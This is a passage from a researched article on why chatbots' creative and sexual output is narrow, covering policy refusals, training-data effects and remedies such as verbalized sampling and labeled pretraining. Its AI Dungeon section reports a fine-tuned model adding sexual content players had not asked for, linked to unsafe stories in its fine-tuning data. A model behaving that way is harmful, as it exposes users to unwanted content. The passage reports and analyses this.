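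Overcaution would do more harm in health advice than in explicit writing. Stigma leads many people to ask chatbots about sexually transmitted infections, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward safer digital sexual health communication*. Recent studies suggest that chatbots usually answer such questions. In *Generative AI Chatbots as Digital Adjuncts for Sexual Health Information*, researchers posed as a man who has sex with men and asked four chatbots about sex after prostate cancer. All four answered and discussed same-sex practices. They made few errors, which included wrong details about support groups.

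Accuracy varies more. *Evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for providing sexual health information* used 195 questions from callers to a Melbourne clinic, all of which experienced nurses could answer correctly. ChatGPT's overall correctness was 64.8%, compared with 69.3% and 85.2% for two chatbots with customized prompts. Some questions were about local details such as the clinic's opening hours, so part of ChatGPT's lower score may reflect missing local information rather than poor knowledge of sex. These results, which are very different from those of the models that Rathi and Radford trained without medical text, suggest that filters have left commercial chatbots with plenty of clinical knowledge. They don't show whether filters have also left them able to write erotica well.

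### OpenAI's plans for adult content

OpenAI has changed its position on erotica more than once. In a 2024 document that invited feedback, it said it was exploring whether to allow not-safe-for-work content in age-appropriate settings. According to GZERO Media's *The sexy side of AI*, this category covered erotica, extreme gore, slurs and unsolicited profanity. The rules at the time called for a short apology in response to a request for a steamy story set on a train. OpenAI's example of a wrong response was the opening of a fluent, if hackneyed, love story.

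In August 2025, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman cited the lack of a "sex bot avatar" in ChatGPT as an example of the company resisting quick growth. Two months later, he announced that verified adults would be able to generate erotica. TechSpot reported that OpenAI had planned to launch this "adult mode" in the first quarter of 2026.

OpenAI twice delayed the launch of ChatGPT's adult mode, then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The OECD's *OpenAI Faces Backlash Over ChatGPT 'Adult Mode'* (2026), an AI-generated summary in its incident monitor, mentions fears about emotional attachment and about age checks that could let millions of minors through. OpenAI said it wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment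 before deciding, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026).

In August 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a stricter ChatGPT for teenagers. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* that it tries to enroll young users automatically, and Elgan (2026) writes in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* that it tightens the limits on explicit sexual content. Separating teenagers from adults could remove one obstacle to an adult mode. But in September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the adult mode still had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic content.

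The reported reasons for the delay concern age checks, attachment and business priorities, not bad writing. OpenAI had filtered some erotic text out of GPT-4's corpus but still announced the feature, so it presumably thought its models could write erotica well enough. Policy is therefore the best-supported explanation for ChatGPT's refusals.

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of 30 developers' usage policies in which OpenAI's was not among the most restrictive on sexual content. Some other developers specifically banned erotic content, nudity or sexual fetishes.

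### AI Dungeon and unrequested sexual content

AI Dungeon had the opposite problem. Players complained that the text-adventure game sometimes introduced sexual content they hadn't asked for. In the game, players type what their character does and a language model writes what happens next. The game's maker, Latitude, used OpenAI's technology and fine-tuned a model on stories written by people.

In 2021, OpenAI's monitoring found that some players were typing words that led Latitude's game to generate sexual stories involving children, according to a Wired report in the AI Incident Database. OpenAI asked Latitude to act immediately. Latitude introduced filters, banned some players by mistake, and had staff review players' stories until that August.

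Wired's account suggests players were responsible, but Latitude says on its AI Dungeon page *OpenAI and Filters* that many of them were not at fault. Community members had found "unsafe data" in the fine-tuning stories, and Latitude admitted it should have screened those stories better. Screen Rant also reported that some players blamed the original stories rather than what later players had typed.

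Latitude's admission is good evidence that unsuitable stories were in the training data and contributed to the problem, but it doesn't show how often sexual content appeared unasked. Much of the sexual content was probably welcome, since a researcher quoted by Vice estimated that almost half of the users were involved with not-safe-for-work stories. Latitude could have measured the effect of the unsuitable stories by fine-tuning one copy of the model on the original data and another on a screened set, then comparing how they continued the same innocent openings.

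The explanation is plausible. In Springer and colleagues' account, fine-tuning passes on the content of example stories whether it is clean or explicit. A fine-tuning set full of tame answers can make a model avoid writing about sex, and one with enough explicit stories can make it bring sex up.

### User demand and the supply of text

Longpre and colleagues compared what people ask chatbots for with what the training data contains. They drew the requests from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table shows their figures alongside those from two later studies.

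| Source | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Sexual role-play in 1,000 WildChat conversations | 12% |
| Gupta and colleagues | Explicit content in 573,453 English WildChat conversations | 10% |
| Chatterji and colleagues | Games and role-play of all kinds in ChatGPT messages | 0.4% |
| Longpre and colleagues | Text in C4 from sites with sensitive content | 0.8% |
| Longpre and colleagues | The same for RefinedWeb | 0.2% |
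| Longpre and colleagues | The same for Dolma | 1.8% |

The two WildChat figures agree better than they seem to. In a check on 300 conversations, 84% of those that Gupta and colleagues' classifier labeled explicit were correct, and it found 69% of the explicit ones. Correcting for both errors gives

10% × 0.84 / 0.69 ≈ 12%

The correction is rough because so few of the 300 conversations were explicit.

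The gap between WildChat and the ChatGPT study comes mostly from who and what the researchers counted. WildChat gave people free chatbot access without an account if they agreed to have their conversations published. Its website mainly attracts technical users, and some may have come to test the models' limits. *Clio* (2024), Anthropic's analysis of chatbot use, found that WildChat conversations also differed markedly from those on Claude's site.

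Gupta and colleagues found that 2% of the WildChat users who requested fiction accounted for more than 80% of the fiction conversations, and one user began nearly the same story thousands of times. Counting only one conversation per user cut fiction's share from 34% to 7.1%. If the share of explicit conversations shrank by the same factor, it would be about 2%.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations and classified one message from each. It excluded deleted conversations and those from banned accounts, logged-out users, users who had said they were under 18, and users who had opted out of sharing data for training. Several of these exclusions probably disproportionately removed sexual conversations, partly because people tend to delete what embarrasses them.

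The 0.4% also doesn't measure sexual content. An erotic story could be counted as writing, and a conversation about someone's sex life as relationships and personal reflection, which made up another 1.9%. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, which covers use up to September 2026, likewise sorts messages by broad topic.

Both sources can miss people who want erotica but go elsewhere because they know ChatGPT refuses to write it. *Me and My Bot* (2026), a study of Reddit communities for AI companions, found that sexual role-play was the focus of less than 8% of posts about relationships with chatbots. That figure may also understate interest, because people may not want to discuss sexual role-play in public.

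The supply figures are even less certain. Longpre and colleagues labeled whole websites, so they may have missed erotic stories on general blogging platforms. Their "sensitive" category includes hate speech and illegal material as well as pornography. The margin of error for C4 is one percentage point, which is larger than the estimate.

The number of good examples matters more than their share of the training text, so even a real gap between 12% of requests and 0.8% of training text wouldn't show that models lack the skill. If the C4 estimate is right, 0.8% of its 156 billion tokens is about 1.2 billion, though filtering with the word list had removed the pages with the bluntest vocabulary. Shares also differ widely for news, which made up fewer than 1% of the WildChat requests, while news sites supplied nearly 40% of the text from C4's largest sources.

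A model can get the details of an unusual subject right and still write about it badly, as one WildChat conversation shows. A user asked GPT-4 for a scene in which two characters from the video game *Persona 4* turn out to be evil and in love. Gupta and colleagues found that the model used the right setting and supporting cast, but had the couple bluntly announce their relationship to their friends. The request was just as blunt, and the user may have been happy with the result.

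## Attempts to restore range

The remedy that works for bland or repetitive output can help identify the cause. If rewording the prompt brings back variety, the model was still able to produce it. If only new training data helps, the model may have lacked that ability, though training can also bring out an ability the model already had.

### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed alongside their theory about familiar text, needs no training. The user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, rather than for a single joke. In another version, the user asks only for answers with a probability below 0.10, which pushes the model towards unusual ones.

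The proposed explanation is that post-training makes a model give the most typical response to any request. A request for one joke gets the most typical joke, while a request for several jokes with probabilities gets a set that represents the whole range. In one check, Claude 4 Sonnet listed US states with probabilities that closely matched how often each state appears in RedPajama, an open pretraining corpus. Ordinary requests for a state kept returning the same few, such as California and Texas.

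The paper also gives examples of stories that begin "Without a goodbye". The three stories written with an ordinary prompt are all about a woman called Elara who vanishes from her partner's home. "Elara" is one of the names that Hamilton and Mimno found repeatedly in AI fiction. With verbalized sampling, the stories are about an email from an old friend, the last star going out, and a DJ who collapses at work.

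Across poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as semantically diverse as an ordinary prompt did. In a test on checkpoints of Tulu 3, a set of openly documented models built on Llama 3.1 70B, the base model scored 45.4% for diversity on poems. After preference tuning, the score was 10.8% with an ordinary prompt but about 30% with verbalized sampling. Both prompts used the same tuned model, so much of the base model's variety had survived tuning. The comparison slightly favors verbalized sampling, because a model that writes five poems in a row can avoid repeating the earlier ones.

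People also rated how different pairs of answers were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, a plain list gave nearly all of the improvement. Probabilities mattered more for poems and stories.

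Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the quality of the writing. The basic method lowered the scores, though less for larger models, and versions that added reasoning or several rounds of answers raised them for larger models. People rated only variety, so these results don't show whether readers would enjoy the writing more. The method also takes more computation, since the model writes five answers for a user who may want one.

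### How strongly raters favor familiar text

Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public collection of human ratings, to measure raters' preference for familiar text. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal scores for correctness, then calculated each answer's probability under the base version of Llama 3.1 405B. Raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 percentage points as the difference in probability went from one standard deviation below the average to one above. The increase was 19 points when they used a second base model.

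In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one about 54% to 62% of the time. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one of these datasets, so that result doesn't measure human preferences. Clear writing is also easier to predict than muddled writing, so some of the HelpSteer effect may come from raters preferring clarity.

The size of the effect is easy to overestimate. The estimate of α, the strength of the taste, was 0.57, but it used the average log probability per token, while the sharpening formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. If every answer has n tokens, the formula should raise the original probabilities to the power

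1 + α/(nβ)

With β at 0.1, using 0.57 in the original formula would give a power of 6.7. After the correction for length, the power is about 1.4 for a 15-token joke and only 1.06 for a 100-token paragraph. The measured taste could therefore make short jokes noticeably more repetitive, but it is probably too weak to explain by itself why long stories are so alike.

### Are the probabilities necessary?

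*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares verbalized sampling with a simpler prompt that asks for every possible answer. Its score is the total quality of the distinct answers divided by the highest possible total. For 50 answers to open-ended requests, GPT-4o scored 11.0% with the simple prompt, 8.7% when that prompt also asked for probabilities, and 7.3% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. A small Llama model scored 10.0%, 9.2% and 9.1% with the same three prompts.

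This suggests that much of the benefit comes from writing answers in a list. But Zhang and colleagues usually asked for only five creative answers at a time, and they also wanted to match how common each answer is, which this score doesn't measure.

Long lists also have drawbacks. With a randomly chosen model and one answer per request, 50 attempts gave about 14 distinct answers with an average quality of 4.9 out of 10. Asking for a list gave about 28 distinct answers, but their average quality was 3.7. Quality also fell towards the end of each list. On another set of requests, answers in lists were about a third as long. A reward model assigned the quality scores, and if such models reproduce raters' preference for familiar answers, some good but unusual answers may have scored too low.

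Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, give a starker example. They told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 attempts. Raising the temperature can't fix this. On some of their tests, the raw scores of the top two answers differed by 14, so getting a 70/30 split would take a temperature of

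14 / ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 16.5

and the maximum that OpenAI allows is 2.

GPT-4o could describe the 70/30 split correctly, but the prompt had already stated it, so a test on opinion surveys is more informative. Jang and colleagues had the model answer 100 questions in the role of 100 different Americans, one at a time. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match with the real survey results and 1 is no overlap, the error was 0.46. When they asked the model how Americans would answer, the error fell to 0.22. The model evidently had more information about the range of opinion than its individual answers showed.

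The same paper links the problem to post-training. On a set of sampling tests, the error was 0.20 for the Qwen2.5 base model and 0.54 for its instruction-tuned version. It was 0.17 for a version pretrained on trillions more tokens, so further training does not always cause the problem.

*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) reports that putting some of the base model's original layers back into the post-trained model also increased variety on questions with many correct answers, while keeping accuracy high. This still helped when the prompt used verbalized sampling, so prompting alone had not recovered all the lost variety.

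### Labels that keep stories varied

Springer and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time", and another model used one word each to describe eight features of every story, including its main character, location and genre. More varied words meant a higher diversity score. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger post-trained models generally wrote less varied ones. Asking for up to 32 stories at once increased variety but did not close the gap between base and post-trained models.

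The team attributes this to larger models copying the fine-tuning examples' narrow range of subjects more closely. Training on more examples made the stories even less varied. In a more direct test, the team trained models on about 200,000 simple stories covering 5, 14 or 48 topics. With ordinary fine-tuning, models trained on a wider range of topics also wrote about a wider range. This is better evidence than a comparison of two companies' training data, because the number and style of the examples stayed roughly the same.

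One remedy starts in pretraining. One language model adds short labels to each passage, such as its topic, location and characters, and a new model trains on the labels followed by the passage. The fine-tuning examples have labels too, but at that stage the model isn't trained to predict them. It therefore learns how to write a good answer without learning to favor the examples' subjects. When a user asks for a story, the model first writes labels that the user doesn't see, perhaps giving Baghdad as the location, and then writes a story to fit them.

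| Parameters | Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Training with labels | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

The paper emphasizes the 85%, the best of the three results. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning changed little. The stories were more varied than stories of the same quality from ordinary fine-tuning, with quality judged by another language model. Some were strange, though. One of the paper's examples opens with soaring crime and a decline in "the medical field", which sounds more like a garbled news report than a fairy tale.

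Adding labels only during fine-tuning helped little, so a developer can't easily apply this remedy to an existing model. The base model already told varied stories without labels, so the need to repeat pretraining doesn't prove that a model lacked the knowledge to tell them. Labeling the corpus took about three days on a machine with eight high-end processors, longer than the two days it took to train the largest model. Developers can reuse the labels for bigger models, but those usually need more text, which would also need labels.

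### Fine-tuning on an author's books

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested whether new data could improve literary style. The researchers asked writers trained in master of fine arts programs to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same task. For 30 of the authors, they also fine-tuned ChatGPT on that author's complete works.

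Twenty-eight readers with MFA training and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. The MFA-trained readers had also written the human excerpts, but none judged their own.

The paper reports odds ratios, which make the preferences look stronger than they were. For instance, it gives 8.16 for how well the fine-tuned model matched an author's style in the eyes of MFA-trained readers. That figure divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. If readers choose the AI excerpt with probability p, the ratio is

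(p/(1 − p))²

so p is about 74%, as the paper also reports. Converting the other ratios in the same way gives these approximate shares of comparisons won by the AI excerpt:

| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained: closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| MFA-trained: better written | 27% | 58% |
| General: closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
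| General: better written | 57% | 70% |

MFA-trained readers went from clearly preferring human writing to modestly preferring the AI's. General readers already slightly preferred the prompted models' writing, though they barely agreed with one another. The complaint that AI prose is bad may therefore partly reflect experienced readers' standards.

Fine-tuning also removed much of what makes AI prose recognizable. A leading detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Clichés and similar features accounted for about 16% of the link between sounding like AI and being rejected by MFA-trained readers, so avoiding clichés would probably not be enough to win those readers over.

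These results show that a fine-tuned model can write short passages outside the usual chatbot style. They don't show whether the books taught the model a new style or brought out one it had already learned. ChatGPT may well have seen many of the books in pretraining. The amount of text by each author made little difference to the results, which fits the second explanation, but a model might also learn a new style from a single book. Fine-tuning another copy on the same amount of fiction by other authors would help show which explanation is right.

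The study didn't measure output diversity either. A model fine-tuned on Annie Ernaux may write well but sound like Ernaux every time. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost a median of $81 per author, excluding the human work of turning that text into a novel.

### Deleting text or labeling it

A developer who doesn't want a chatbot to be abusive by default can delete abusive text from the corpus, or label it and later tell the model to avoid text with that label. The second approach is called conditional pretraining. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) describes putting one marker before good passages and another before bad ones. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) describes adding labels or written instructions to some toxic and some harmless texts, because deletion was expected to make models worse at detecting bias.

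In an early comparison, removing toxic documents from the training data led to less toxic output than labeling them. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) further trained GPT-2 on about 150,000 documents, then generated 25 continuations of each prompt. The model produced toxic text at least once for 23% of harmless prompts after training on only harmless documents, compared with 44% after training on a mixture with toxicity labels.

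However, GPT-2 was trained on labels only after it had finished its main training. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* found that introducing markers this late temporarily made models less capable and worse behaved. Maini and colleagues' warning labels also worked much better when introduced in pretraining than only in fine-tuning. The GPT-2 result is therefore a poor guide to what labels can do when they are used from the start of training.

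Web addresses can serve as labels too. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each document's web address before its text during pretraining. Starting a prompt with Wikipedia's address made the output less toxic, even with an ordinary model, but the effect was stronger with the model trained on addresses. The output probably also sounded more like an encyclopedia. In principle, a forum's address could elicit casual language, so developers wouldn't have to delete banter from the training data to keep it out of business emails.

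Adding markers to training text and deleting text from it both have side effects. Models trained with markers can do worse on text without them, though leaving some of the training text unmarked may help. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) found that deletion slightly lowered scores on standard tests of text prediction. This may be partly because one test contains words from common blocklists, so a filter that works as intended will lower the score.

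Labels also repeat a classifier's mistakes, so if it marks a harmless dialect as toxic, a model told to avoid toxic text may avoid that dialect too. Labels don't help a developer who wants a model to lack knowledge of a subject, such as medicine in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, because the model still learns from labeled text. With slang and erotica, developers more often want to control when the material appears, so labels seem a better fit, but none of these experiments tested labels on either.

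### Variety that comes from mistakes

Greater variety can also come with lower quality. In Liu and colleagues' tests on real users' requests, the model with the best overall score for diversity had only a billion parameters. It gave about 43 distinct answers out of 50, but their average quality was 3.0, compared with 3.7 for a model chosen at random. Picking the best of 18 models for each request would have raised the overall score from 23.8% to 33.0%. A program trained to make that choice in advance reached 26.3%, so switching models can help, but the best one is hard to predict.

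*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* uses the variety of human answers as the target. It divides the chance that two of a model's answers match by the chance that two people's answers match, so a score above 1 means the model is too repetitive and below 1 means it is too varied. Before fine-tuning, three of four models scored between 1.6 and 2.9 on survey questions. On programming problems, which were scored by code similarity, scores ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Fine-tuning on enough human answers reduced both excess repetition and excess variety.

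Developers can also change post-training to encourage variety. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several methods, including training on many different valid answers, keeping rare but good answers in preference data, and rewarding novelty alongside usefulness. The last two need a reliable way to tell a good unusual answer from a bad one, which is hard for jokes and fiction.

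### Diagnosing a narrow model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for teasing birthday messages in Glasgow slang, and it writes polite greeting cards instead. The following checks are listed roughly in order of the resources they require, starting with the least.

1. **Test its knowledge.** Ask the model to explain a dozen slang terms and to choose the correct use of each from two sentences. If it passes only with a glossary and some real messages in the prompt, it probably lacked information.

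2. **Change the prompt.** Specify the slang and tone, ask for a list, or assign different personas. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) also tests random strings of characters and higher temperatures, though some commercial models don't allow temperature changes while reasoning. If possible, remove the chat formatting, since Yun, An and colleagues, in *The Price of Format*, found that it makes answers more alike even at high temperatures. Someone who knows the slang should discard the mistakes before counting the different messages. A kind of message with a 5% chance of appearing will be missing from 20 attempts about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), so a few failures prove little.

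3. **Compare the base model.** If it is public, give it several real messages and let it write the next one. If it does well but the assistant fails with every prompt, post-training is the likely cause. If both fail, a coverage gap is more likely.

4. **Add data.** Fine-tune one copy of the base model on real Glasgow messages and another on the same amount of other informal writing. If only the first improves, the Glasgow messages made the difference. Then test it on slang that was missing from those messages. If it uses those words correctly too, it probably knew them already.
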